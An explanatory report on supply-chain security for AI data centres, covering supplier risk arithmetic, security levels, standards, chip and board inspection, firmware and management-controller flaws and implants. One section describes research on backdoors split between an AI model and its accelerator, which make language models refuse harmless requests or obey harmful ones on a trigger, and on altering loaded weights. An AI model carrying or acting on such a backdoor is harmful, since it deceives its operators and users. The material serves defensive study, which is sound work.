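If a site has 200 suppliers and each has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year, the probability that none is compromised is 0.99^200, or about 0.13. The chance that at least one is compromised is therefore about 87 per cent. The 1 per cent is an assumption, not a measurement, but halving either the risk from each supplier or the number of suppliers still leaves a 63 per cent chance. To bring the chance below 10 per cent with 200 suppliers, each supplier's yearly risk would have to be below about one in 1,900.

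Most break-ins at suppliers probably never lead to a tampered product. In 2024 criminals used ransomware to attack Bender, a German company that supplies power equipment for data centres. Lee classes this partly as a supply-chain attack and writes that it affected a data centre's power and operations, but the specific access Lee describes was to account, financial and banking data.

The formula can allow for this by replacing *p* with *pq*, where *q* is the chance that a compromised supplier leads to a malicious delivery that gets past the site's own checks. If *q* is one in five, the 87 per cent falls to 33 per cent. A site can lower *q* by improving its checks, though it has little influence over *p*.

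Suppliers are not independent in practice, because they share suppliers of their own. In 2025 attackers compromised a few popular software packages in a campaign called Shai-Hulud, and routine updates carried the malicious code into as many as 25,000 projects, according to RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*. The commentary also notes that advanced chips depend on a few manufacturing and packaging sites.

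When suppliers share software, the simple formula, which assumes independence, overstates how often a compromise happens and badly understates the chance of many at once. Suppose each of the 200 suppliers still has a total risk of about 1 per cent a year, but half of it comes from one library that they all use. The chance of at least one compromise in a year drops from 87 to 63 per cent, because some compromises that would have happened in separate years now happen together. But there is now a 0.5 per cent chance each year that all 200 are compromised at once, which would practically never happen if the risks were independent.

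This matters most where a site relies on one supplier's device to protect it if another supplier's device is compromised. For links between buildings, Thiergart and colleagues call for two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that an attacker has to defeat both. If each device independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that both fail that year is 0.01 per cent. If half of each device's risk comes from a chip or library that the two share, the chance that both fail is about 0.5 per cent, fifty times as high. Before relying on a second supplier, a site should compare the two bills of materials for shared parts.

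Buying half the servers from one manufacturer and half from another nearly doubles the chance that some are compromised, but an attacker who succeeds with one manufacturer gets only half the servers.

### Choosing an attacker to plan for

The most widely used scale comes from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, who defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) in the RAND Corporation's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes a system that could probably withstand a certain grade of attacker:

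- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional criminals looking for easy opportunities.
- SL3: organised criminal groups and insiders.
- SL4: the ordinary operations of the most capable state agencies.
- SL5: those agencies' top-priority operations.

For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues imagine an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

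Operators have to decide for themselves which attacker to expect, because the levels do not specify one. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later report that adapts the scale to research ideas, calls its framework "conditional rather than prescriptive". The framework describes the protection needed against a given attacker and leaves the choice of attacker to the reader.

That choice should start from what the site holds and who would gain from stealing or sabotaging it. The 2024 levels concern the theft of weights, but a supply-chain attacker may prefer sabotage. For example, a site that runs a freely downloadable model has no weights worth stealing, but a hostile state may still want to corrupt the model if it helps to control a power grid. The operator should therefore choose the levels for theft and sabotage separately.

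The ranking depends on which attacker the site plans for. A criminal group can publish a malicious software package, steal a supplier's password or bribe a technician, but it is unlikely to alter a chip in the factory. If the invented site plans for SL3, it should concentrate on drivers, packages, downloaded models and visits, and accept the accelerators largely on trust. If it plans for SL5, the accelerators return to the top of the ranking and even the cables need attention.

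Operators also have to decide early which attackers to plan for. An accelerator takes years to design, and a customer who wants a security feature in it must ask before the design is fixed. IAPS adds that building protection in at the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. The decision should reflect what the site will hold in several years, rather than on opening day. Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from leading AI companies. The group wants those companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

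Most sites will choose a level below SL5, and some may have no alternative. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether a private company can vet its staff well enough for SL5 without government help. An operator who settles for SL3 accepts that a determined state would probably succeed, and it is better to record that decision.

### Which standards exist in late 2026

IAPS, drawing on 21 experts in cybersecurity and hardware security, argues that AI data centres need their own security standard and that none exists. One reason is that a company that loses its model to a foreign state suffers only part of the harm, which also falls on national security and its competitors, so it will tend to spend too little on protection. A standard would let governments set security conditions for purchases and exports, and let companies with good security prove it to insurers and customers.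 IAPS proposes writing the standard in phases, starting with current good practice and working up to defences against states. It also wants governments to help move the production of key components out of China.

Several documents have since filled part of the gap. In May 2026 NIST published the final version of SP 800-234 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), which covers high-performance computing systems, including those that train AI models. It adds specific advice to 60 of the security measures in NIST's "moderate" baseline, a general catalogue for systems of medium importance.

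That advice apparently doesn't cover supply chains. The public draft of *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve supply-chain measures, including supplier reviews, inspection and checks for counterfeits, and leaves them all unchanged from the general catalogue. They still apply, but the draft adds no guidance on how to inspect an accelerator.

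SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson's draft of July 2026, is specifically about AI data centres. It describes threats from tampered hardware, software, datasets and models, and repeats that these sites lack established standards. But it covers only the computing environment and leaves the supply chain, staff, and power and cooling systems to separate work. NIST took comments on the draft until 25 September 2026.

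The European standards body ETSI has published TS 104 033, a set of security requirements for the computing platforms that host AI (Help Net Security, *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*). The requirements cover the platform but not the whole site, which also includes pumps, cables and visitors.

The SL5 standard is the only one of these documents written to defend against the strongest attackers, and it is a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026). It requires a supplier inventory, a choice of suppliers where the market allows, physical inspection before first use, and the same security terms in subcontractors' contracts as in the main contract. For most of these measures, it refers readers to NIST's general supply-chain guidance, SP 800-161.

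Its most specific addition is to test sample accelerators before accepting them. The operator confirms that the server cannot read the accelerator's protected memory, that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware and that attestation works. These checks would catch a missing or broken protection, but not an extra circuit that stays inactive during the test.

An operator who must act now can start from a proven general catalogue and add to it, as both NIST and the SL5 group did. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends this until a specific standard is ready. The operator can use SP 800-234 as the base, take supply-chain measures from SP 800-161 and the SL5 draft, and add the building's own equipment by hand.

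### Whether compliance lists give false comfort

A site can meet every requirement of a standard and still let in an implant. The infected USB drive at the Japanese army headquarters in Itami was on the equipment register, and staff trusted it for that reason. Guo and Tomlinson note that audits traditionally record a single moment, while an AI data centre changes all the time. Lists also favour what is easy to document. A supplier can ship a tampered product with a complete bill of materials, and the paperwork will pass. IAPS concedes that foreign attackers frequently breach high-security government systems, which have had detailed rules for decades.

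These are good reasons not to treat a certificate as proof, but they don't show that sites would be as safe without the rules. Breaches of government systems show that rules are not enough to stop the best attackers, but nobody knows how many weaker attackers the same rules stopped. RAND researchers who studied security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries found that requirements are one of four elements that make rules work. The others are capable leadership and institutions, verification that companies comply, and enforcement when they don't. The complaint about false comfort applies mostly to lists of requirements without verification and enforcement.

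A site can do some of the verification itself by turning each line into a test that it might fail. Staff can open a randomly chosen server and try to trace every part to an inventory entry. A manager can ask a colleague to carry in an unregistered drive to see whether anyone stops it, or to plug in a registered one to see whether anyone insists on the virus check. At Itami, where staff skipped that check for months, the registered-drive test would probably have revealed the problem on the first day.

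## Inspecting chips, boards and servers before installation

With an accurate inventory, staff know which servers have arrived and which parts should be inside them, but they still have to judge whether somebody altered those parts before delivery. Their chances of detecting a change depend heavily on where the attacker got access, because a change to a chip's design reaches every buyer of that chip, while a change made in a warehouse may affect only one server.

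### From the design file to the loading dock

Most companies that design chips don't own a factory. They design the circuit, often using ready-made blocks bought from other firms, and send the finished layout as a file to a foundry, a contract chip manufacturer. The foundry uses the file to make masks, the patterned plates used to print the circuit onto silicon. A packaging plant then encloses the chip and, for an AI accelerator, mounts memory beside it. An assembly plant solders the package to a circuit board along with many other parts, and a server manufacturer builds the board into a server. Freight companies carry the server to the site, sometimes through a distributor's warehouse.

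| Stage | Who could alter the product | What the change would take | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Design staff, or a firm that supplies a block of circuitry | Inside access and expertise, but no factory work | Every buyer of the chip |
| Foundry | Someone who intercepts the design file, an employee, or the foundry itself | Anything from a small edit to a file to a changed manufacturing process | Usually every chip made from that file |
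| Packaging | The packaging plant | An extra or substitute chip that fits inside the package | A batch |
| Board assembly | The assembly plant or a subcontractor | An extra part and somewhere to connect it | A batch, or selected boards |
| Shipping and storage | A carrier, a warehouse, or an agency with power over them | A prepared implant and some hours alone with the parcel | One customer |

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that one person with access to the files could be enough to carry out an attack at a foundry. Chips consist largely of standard cells, small pieces of logic that the designer picks from a library. Swapping one cell for another from the same library doesn't disturb normal production, so the attacker doesn't need anyone else at the foundry to cooperate. Once the masks exist, the same change requires new ones,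 which cost millions of dollars for an advanced chip. A foundry attack therefore tends to reach every buyer, even if the attacker wants to target only some of them.

Altering a board is much cheaper. Wired reported in 2019 that the security researcher Monta Elkins had hidden a chip on a firewall's circuit board using about $200 worth of equipment. Professional implants cost more. In December 2013, Der Spiegel published a catalogue of tools from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. It lists a USB plug with a built-in radio for reaching isolated computers at about $20,000 each in lots of fifty. Neither price includes the harder task of getting hold of the right equipment unnoticed.

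### The pagers, the intercepted parcels and the Supermicro dispute

The best-proven case of hardware tampering involved pagers, not computers. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers that the armed group Hezbollah had given its members exploded, most of them in Lebanon. Lebanon's health ministry counted at least 12 dead and more than 2,700 injured. Hand-held radios exploded the next day. Israel's prime minister later acknowledged approving the operation. The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company that had licensed its name to a firm in Budapest. According to the New York Times and the Washington Post, Israeli intelligence was behind both the firm and the production, so the attackers controlled the whole product line and did not need to intercept a genuine shipment.

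Reuters reported in October 2024 that Hezbollah had put some of the pagers through airport-style scanners, which raised no alarm. The explosive was inside the battery pack. Comparing one pager with another would not have helped, because they were all alike. But battery experts told Reuters that the pack stored far less energy than a battery of its weight should. A buyer might have noticed this by weighing the battery and running a discharge test, even without a clean sample for comparison.

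In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA article from June 2010 in which a manager described how the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to its targets, installed implants at a secret location, repackaged the equipment and sent it on. A photograph showed staff opening a box from Cisco, the network equipment manufacturer. The published files do not establish how often the agency did this, and they contain no evidence that Cisco knew. In 2015 a Cisco executive said the company had begun sending equipment for some sensitive customers to addresses with no connection to them. This makes it harder for an interceptor to know which parcel to open, and it costs far less than inspecting the contents.

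The most famous case is also the least certain. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added a chip about the size of a grain of rice to server boards from the American company Supermicro while subcontractors in China were making them. It said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Most of its sources were anonymous. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in detail, and the American and British cybersecurity authorities said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro then hired an outside firm, which tested samples of its boards and found no malicious hardware. In February 2021 Bloomberg published a longer account, based on more than 50 sources, that also alleged altered firmware and a secret American investigation. Supermicro rejected that account too, and Bloomberg has stood by its reporting.

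Nobody has publicly shown an altered Supermicro board or published a technical analysis of one. If almost 30 companies had received altered boards, somebody should have been able to produce one in eight years, so the lack of one is strong evidence against the 2018 story as Bloomberg told it. The clean samples are weaker evidence, because an attacker who targeted a few customers would have left nearly all the boards unaltered. Elkins's demonstration makes such an attack believable but is not evidence that this one happened. A site has good reason to check its boards for added parts whatever it concludes about Supermicro.

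### Seals, scales and X-rays

A supplier can close a crate with numbered seals, photograph them and send the photographs by another route, so that staff at the site can check the seals against them before accepting delivery. But Roger Johnston's group at the American national laboratories Los Alamos and Argonne tested hundreds of kinds of seal and reported defeating them all, usually quickly and with simple tools. The NSA article describes repackaging as an ordinary step in intercepting shipments. A seal still slows the interceptor, especially if its surface has a random pattern that is hard to copy, but it does not protect against changes made before the supplier applied it.

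Weighing a complete server reveals only heavy additions, because an AI server can weigh more than 100 kilograms and an added chip can weigh well under a gram. Weighing works better on separate parts, such as power supplies and batteries, for which the supplier can state a weight and how much it may vary.

An X-ray of a circuit board can reveal a part hidden under another part, and software can compare the image with one from a board known to be good. Mismatches are often harmless, because manufacturers substitute equivalent components when their usual ones run short. The site needs the supplier's record of these substitutions, or its staff will soon learn to ignore mismatches.

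X-rays are much less useful for inspecting the inside of a chip. Dorschel and colleagues note that non-destructive methods either cannot resolve enough detail or require a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator used as a light source. No image of a board or chip can reveal altered firmware in its memory, so firmware needs separate checks.

### Electrical and side-channel tests

Chip manufacturers test their products by feeding in signals and checking what comes out. A typical hardware Trojan has a trigger, which responds to a rare condition, and a payload, which does the harm. Testing exposes the Trojan only if a test signal meets that condition. If the trigger were a single 64-bit number, a machine that tried a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

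Side-channel testing instead measures physical effects such as power use, timing and radio emissions. A dormant Trojan may still draw a little power, so an inspector can compare the chip with one known to be clean. But *ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) explains that measurement noise and normal differences between good chips can hide the effect, particularly when the Trojan is almost never active. The method also needs high-quality measurements or a detailed physical model of the chip.

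A site without a chip known to be clean could measure all its accelerators and look for outliers. This might expose a few altered units in a large delivery, but it would find nothing if every unit had the same Trojan.

### Comparing a chip with its design under a microscope

The most direct check is to take a chip apart, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) is the main test of this method. It used four chips from successive manufacturing generations, each with finer features than the last. One researcher, who had designed the chips, acted as the attacker. Because he could not alter the chips after manufacture, he added or replaced ten cells in each chip's design files so that they no longer matched the real chip. His colleagues then removed the silicon from the back of each chip,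 photographed the lowest layer and searched for the differences without knowing where they were.

| Generation | Cells on the chip | Changes found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | about 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | about 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | about 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | about 36 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. The slides are inconsistent about how many of the ten changes were additions and how many were replacements, but the totals are consistent, and all three misses were replacements. Additions are easier to spot because they appear where the plan has only filler. Dirt was a large part of the problem, and a speck of dust or a hair could cover a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip, according to Ruhr University Bochum's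 *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The researchers expected cleaner rooms, better microscopes and machine learning to improve the result.

Dorschel and colleagues applied an improved method to the same photographs and found all 40 changes, including the three missed earlier. But the attacker in the original test had picked cells at random, whereas a real attacker would pick cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues therefore compared the patterns of tiny vertical connections visible in the images, for all cells with the same width but different functions. They found five pairs with identical patterns on the 28-nanometre chip, one at 40 nanometres, none at 65 and one at 90. Many of the closest pairs were a cell and its logical opposite, such as one that passes a signal on unchanged and one that reverses it.

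To see what an attacker could do with such pairs, the researchers modified the layout of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They checked this in simulation and did not manufacture the chip. Any test that attempts a forbidden operation would reveal this Trojan, and a version that waited for a trigger would need many more swaps. Designers can prevent the problem by leaving the lookalike cells out of sensitive chips, which the researchers expect to have little effect on area or speed. A large buyer could ask its chip supplier to do so.

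Inspecting a current accelerator this way would take far more work. The 28-nanometre images covered less than one square millimetre and took 36 hours, while the main chip in Nvidia's H100 measures 814 square millimetres. At the same rate, one microscope would need about three and a half years, and the H100's features are much finer. Purpose-built equipment is faster. The inspector would also need the layout file, which chip companies guard closely, so in practice the buyer would have to persuade the chip company to give the file to a laboratory that both sides trust.

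### How many samples to destroy

A chip that has gone through this process is useless afterwards, so a site can inspect only a sample. Suppose that one board in 10,000 carries an implant and the site destroys 300. By the same arithmetic as for many suppliers, the chance of finding at least one implant is 1 − 0.9999^300, or about 3 per cent. This assumes that the inspectors always recognise an altered board. If they recognise it with probability *d*, and a share *f* of the boards is altered, the chance that *n* samples reveal the tampering is

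1 − (1 − *fd*)^*n*

The table shows how quickly the result changes with the share altered, again with perfect inspectors (*d* = 1).

| Share of boards altered | Chance that 300 samples reveal it | Samples needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 10 | almost 100% | 29 |
| All | 100% | 1 |

Sampling is a good defence against mass tampering. If somebody altered the design that the factory works from, every copy has the change, so one thorough inspection can be enough. The result is also useful to every other buyer, so customers could share the cost of a laboratory. The inspectors need a reference from before the change, because an altered chip will match a reference file that contains the same change.

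Sampling is nearly useless against targeted tampering. Suppose an interceptor altered one of the 500 servers at the invented site from the previous section. Destructively inspecting ten of them would have a 2 per cent chance of finding the altered one and, at an assumed $300,000 per server, would cost $3 million. A quick, non-destructive check of all 500 that could detect only half of such implants would have a 50 per cent chance. The site would do better to spend the money on X-raying or photographing every board, and on making its orders hard to pick out in transit.

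The attackers in the pager operation did not have to choose between mass and targeted tampering. They altered every pager, but as far as anyone has reported, only the target bought them, so no other customer was likely to take one apart. A site can avoid being the only customer by buying products that many unrelated customers also use.

Inspecting more samples does not help if the method cannot detect the change. With lookalike cells, *d* is zero for every copy, no matter how many chips are destroyed.

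### Attacks split between the chip and the model

Inspecting an AI model and its chip separately can miss a backdoor that is split between them. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack on image recognition. On ordinary hardware, the altered model identifies pictures correctly, even those with the attacker's trigger, but on the altered chip the trigger produces the answer the attacker wants. The attacker in this study is a supplier that builds a custom accelerator for a customer's model, typically for a small device such as a sensor. The study does not cover commercial graphics processors.

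The attack succeeded every time on three standard image sets, with almost no loss of accuracy on other images, and it evaded leading tools for finding backdoors in models. The extra circuitry added as little as 0.01 per cent to the chip's area and power use. The researchers call the Trojan undetectable, but its ability to evade hardware tests is a prediction, since they considered those tests impractical and did not run them.

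*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, November 2026) applied the method to language models. It assumes a supplier that receives a customer's model and returns it with an accelerator, having altered both. On the altered chip, a trigger made the altered Qwen2.5-3B model refuse harmless requests 99.9 per cent of the time. On ordinary hardware, the same altered model refused 3.3 per cent of the time, about as often as the original. A trigger that made Llama-2-7B comply with harmful requests worked 82 per cent of the time on the altered chip and never on ordinary hardware. The trigger can also be a word that the model writes while answering, which a filter on incoming prompts would miss.

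None of the tools that examined the model alone found a reliable sign of the attack. A scanner designed to recover hidden triggers from the weights failed in every test. WeightWatch, which monitors a model's internal activity, did no better than chance, although it caught every triggered input from a conventional backdoor stored entirely in the weights. Testing the model and chip together sometimes worked. One method caught 93 to 97 per cent of triggered prompts in the simplest version of the harmful-request attack, but at most 12 per cent in a version designed to evade it.

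The hardware evidence is thinner. In a small open-source accelerator design, the Trojan raised estimated power use from 10.294 to 10.301 watts. The researchers simulated between 50,000 and 100,000 random inputs without triggering it, and they argue from its structure that existing Trojan detectors would miss it. They did no physical tests. The accelerator was designed for a toy model, so the success rates for the large models appear to come from imitating the altered chip in software.

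These attacks apply more to a company that orders a custom chip than to a data centre that buys standard accelerators and loads its own weights. A data centre that trains its own model and checks that nobody has changed the weights prevents the attacker from planting half of the backdoor. A company that must give its model to the chip supplier should at least test the finished system, and could rerun a random selection of real requests on hardware from another source. If a request triggered the backdoor, the two systems would give different answers, although ordinary rounding differences would make the comparison harder.

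A malicious chip can also do harm without any trigger. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) examines an attack in which a foundry or circuit supplier makes small wiring changes to the parts of an accelerator that multiply numbers. The chip calculates correctly when new, but some transistors wear out sooner than they should, so signals eventually arrive too late and the results contain errors. After four simulated years, the average loss of accuracy was 51 per cent for image-recognition networks, 26 per cent for a network that classifies molecules and 14 per cent for a transformer, the type of model behind current language systems.

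Such a chip would probably pass factory tests, because it gives correct answers at first and contains no added circuitry. The timing margin that designers leave for normal ageing also hides the damage in the early years. The researchers only simulated the sabotage, in 22-nanometre circuits, and did not test any way of detecting it. If the foundry made the change, comparing the chip's wiring layers with the design should reveal it, but photographs of the lowest layer alone might not. Manufacturers already run sample chips hot and at high voltage to speed up ageing, and such tests might expose the sabotage before installation.

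### What AI-assisted verification finds

A chip's circuits can't be corrected after it is made, so the cheapest time to find a Trojan or a mistake is while the design is still a file. AI tools now do part of this work. Popryho and colleagues' method learns the regular patterns in a chip's wiring and ranks every logic gate by how unusual its connections are. It needs neither a clean copy for comparison nor labelled examples of Trojans. In the largest test, a design with 9.87 million nodes and 171 Trojan nodes, the top 10 per cent of the ranking contained 90 per cent of the Trojan nodes.

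Ten per cent of that design is almost a million nodes, far more than people can check by hand, although finding one piece of a Trojan may lead an analyst to the rest. Results on smaller circuits varied widely. On two, the top 10 per cent contained only 10 to 12 per cent of the Trojan nodes, hardly better than picking at random. The researchers had inserted the Trojans themselves or taken them from a public collection. An attacker who knows the method could try to make a Trojan look like ordinary wiring.

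Language models can also look for Trojans in the source code that engineers write to describe a chip. *TrojanLoC* (2025) reports a score of 0.99 for identifying modules that contain a Trojan and 0.92 for finding the exact lines, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. These high scores apply only to the Trojans in the test collection.

Other tools search for mistakes. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) applied a largely automated process to one module of NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator design. The module receives configuration commands and passes them to the rest of the chip. In simulation, it forwarded 30 of 31 test commands without checking whether the sender had permission, and the remaining command went to an unused address. Whether this is a real weakness depends on the rest of the finished chip, which may block untrusted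 senders before their commands reach the module.

The strongest recent results concern the root of trust, the component whose correct behaviour every other check assumes. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the source code of three open root-of-trust projects and a short description of what each project must protect. The agents proposed flaws, tried to refute one another's proposals and wrote tests to demonstrate the flaws they could not refute. Maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security problems, though some may be the same flaw found in separate runs. Most were in firmware, but five were in the chip logic of OpenTitan, an open security chip. The scan that found those five cost about $146.

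The agents also missed at least half of the 34 known flaws in the firmware of Caliptra, a root of trust for data-centre chips. They found ten with a cheaper AI model and 17 with a stronger one. With the cheaper model, the reviewing agents dismissed eight real flaws that other agents had found. The human experts were an imperfect standard too. When more than one judged the same finding, they agreed only about half the time, partly because they disagreed about whether a missing precaution counts as a flaw.

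MacDonald and colleagues looked for mistakes, not planted Trojans, though the same search may catch a backdoor disguised as a mistake. But buyers can run these tools only on designs they are allowed to read, and most accelerator designs are secret. An accelerator with an open root of trust such as Caliptra at least lets outsiders examine the part its other protections depend on. Those outsiders still have to trust the foundry to build the design they examined.

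## Verifying firmware and management controllers

Physical inspection can't reveal altered firmware, and reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove it. Firmware starts before the operating system, so malicious firmware can change the operating system as it loads. Antivirus programs start later and can generally inspect only what the lower layers pass to them. Many of a server's components have their own firmware, but the firmware in the baseboard management controller (BMC) is probably the most useful to an attacker.

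### What a management controller can do

The controller has its own processor, memory, operating system and user accounts, and it starts as soon as the server has mains power. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) reports that a single login lets an operator view the server's screen, use its keyboard, switch its power on or off, update its firmware, and start it from a disk image held elsewhere. An attacker with that login can do the same. Researchers showed in 2019 that some controllers could also read the server's memory directly, without the server's operating system detecting it.

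Operators normally reach the controllers over a separate management network. This network keeps ordinary users away from the controllers, but it also provides a second way into every server, and a site may monitor it less closely than the main network. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) notes that companies often treat controllers as the hardware staff's responsibility and leave them out of normal security monitoring.

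The separation can also fail by accident. Many servers share a network port with their controller. *Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026) explains that if the controller's settings reset, it may request an address on whatever network the cable leads to. At an isolated site, a management network with a forgotten link to the office network would undo the air gap.

Even properly separated main and management networks meet inside each server. runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp* argues that "network segmentation means nothing when the bridge is a PCIe bus", the standard connection between parts of a server. On many models, anyone with full control of the operating system can reconfigure the management controller without its password. Malware that arrived in a software package could therefore move from one server to its controller, across the management network to other controllers, and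 into servers it could not reach over the main network.

A counterfeit or second-hand spare part could also be used to attack the management controller without any network. Network cards, power supplies and accelerators communicate with the controller over an internal connection, and Moore found that the controller checks only that a device is attached to it.

### Accidental flaws in controllers

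CVE-2024-54085 is a flaw in MegaRAC, the controller firmware that American Megatrends (AMI) supplies to server manufacturers. It lets an attacker bypass the login and is rated 10 out of 10 for severity. On 25 June 2025 CISA added it to the official US list of flaws that attackers have exploited, though the listing doesn't show how often they have used it. It was the first management-controller flaw on the list, according to *BTS #54*, a podcast from Eclypsium, the firmware-security company that discovered the flaw. Fixing it is slow because AMI's correction has to pass through each server manufacturer, and Maruccia warns in *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk* that some may not have released one.

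HD Moore, co-founder of the network-security company runZero, presented a much larger set of findings at two conferences in August 2026. His team examined 282 firmware versions from 40 manufacturers and used AI models throughout, processing 38 billion tokens (fragments of text or code) in a month. The team confirmed 123 flaws and grouped them into 35 draft advisories for eight vendors. It tested some flaws on nine physical servers and others on simulated ones. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists products from Supermicro, HPE, Dell, AMI, Raritan, H3C and Fujitsu, as well as OpenBMC, an open-source controller system. The company is withholding technical details until the vendors have had time to respond. In September, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC that let attackers bypass the login and gain extra privileges.

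The most widespread weakness is in the design of IPMI, the usual protocol for communicating with management controllers. The standard requires the controller to send a value computed from the account's password before the caller has logged in. An attacker can then test guesses against that value on another computer, where no lockout applies. Dan Farmer, a security researcher, published the problem in 2013. A patch can't remove it without violating the standard, so operators have to switch IPMI off or choose passwords too long to guess.

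Counts of internet-facing controllers with this weakness vary widely. Moore's slides give 24,129, while TechSpot reports as many as 75,000 from the same research. *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, 2026) reports a separate count of more than 36,000 by the company Lava. Moore's scan of controllers inside corporate networks is probably more relevant to an isolated site. TechSpot reports that nearly 29 per cent of the 126,761 controllers in that scan had at least one critical flaw, compared with 54 per cent of the internet-facing ones. The rate may well be higher for isolated controllers than for corporate ones, because staff have to bring in their patches by hand.

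AI hardware has the same problems. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 flaws in controller firmware used in data centres and wrote working exploits for nine. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* credits CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI servers, with finding a high-severity flaw in Supermicro's controllers, though an attacker needs administrator privileges to exploit it.

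Moore first advises switching off IPMI and blocking the server's internal access to its controller. He then recommends giving every controller a unique username and password, a separate network segment, and a dedicated port instead of a shared one. A site can do most of this on the day a server arrives, without waiting for a patch.

### Implants found in firmware

All the flaws above appear to be mistakes, but in August 2026 the security company VulnCheck reported three implants in routers made by Shenzhen Zhibotong Electronics (ZBT). It found the first, which it named ENDLESSDOORS, in the firmware of 20 models. The implant starts when the router boots, disguises itself as a normal system process and contacts a fixed server for commands, which it runs with full privileges. VulnCheck imitated that server and took control of its own test router, according to *Security researchers find surveillance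 implants in Chinese-made routers sold worldwide* (Tom's Hardware).

The other two were in an $88 router that VulnCheck bought from an American supplier, with firmware built in 2019. The Hacker News' *China-Made ZBT Routers Ship With Two Implants Giving Unauthenticated Attackers Root Access* (2026) describes SPEAKINGSTONE, which also contacts a fixed server, and DARKLANTERN, which waits for commands from outside. VulnCheck found 203 devices in 22 countries that responded as DARKLANTERN. This figure counts reachable devices and doesn't show how many an attacker had used.

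It is unclear who wanted these functions, or why. VulnCheck calls SPEAKINGSTONE a surveillance implant, and Tom's Hardware thinks the surveillance was aimed at the Chinese domestic market. A carelessly built remote-support function could look similar. The difference hardly matters to a buyer, because either one gives a stranger control of the router.

An air gap would block the two implants that make outbound connections, and their failed attempts would alert anyone monitoring the network. Malware already inside the network could still use DARKLANTERN. A site might not know that it owns one of these routers, since ZBT also makes them for other brands, but the first half of a device's MAC address can identify the manufacturer. The inventory should record the manufacturer as well as the brand on the case.

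If a device has a factory implant, replacing it is safer than updating its firmware, because the update comes from the same factory. A site that manages its risks from a list of CVE numbers may treat the implant like an accidental flaw, since both receive these numbers.

Someone other than the manufacturer can also install an implant. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, an implant that had been present in HPE management controllers since about 2020 and could wipe the server's disks on command. There is no evidence that HPE shipped it. When an administrator installed new firmware, the implant faked the upgrade and stayed in place. The firmware version that a controller reports is therefore unreliable. Staff can instead read the memory chip with a separate device and compare the program code with the manufacturer's file. This is the same precaution as reading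 the controllers at Natanz from a clean computer.

### Changing a model after it has loaded

On 29 October 2026 Eclypsium published work with Nvidia on what an attacker could do to an AI model from these lower layers. A site may check the hash of a weights file before loading it, but a component with enough privileges can change the weights once they are in memory. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the report as calling this an "integrity gap" between the file that passed the check and the model answering questions.

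The change could be small. A model that writes software might start to weaken security checks or choose an unsafe package, according to the report quoted in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026). In one example, the researchers altered weights, and *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes the effect as invisible to traditional security tools.

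This was a demonstration, and nobody has reported such an attack in use. The attacker needs privileged access first. Geller notes that the server's operating system and drivers are the easiest target, so a firmware implant isn't essential. Reloading the weights from a clean file would normally undo the change, but an implant could alter the model again even after staff had reinstalled everything above the firmware.

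### Secure boot

Secure boot is meant to keep altered firmware from running. The processor first runs a small program that the manufacturer permanently stored in the chip. That program uses a public key, also permanently stored in the chip, to check the signature on the next piece of firmware, and stops if the signature is wrong. Each piece then checks the one after it, up to the operating system. An attacker in a warehouse can still rewrite the memory chip, but the server won't start from it unless the attacker has also stolen a signing key.

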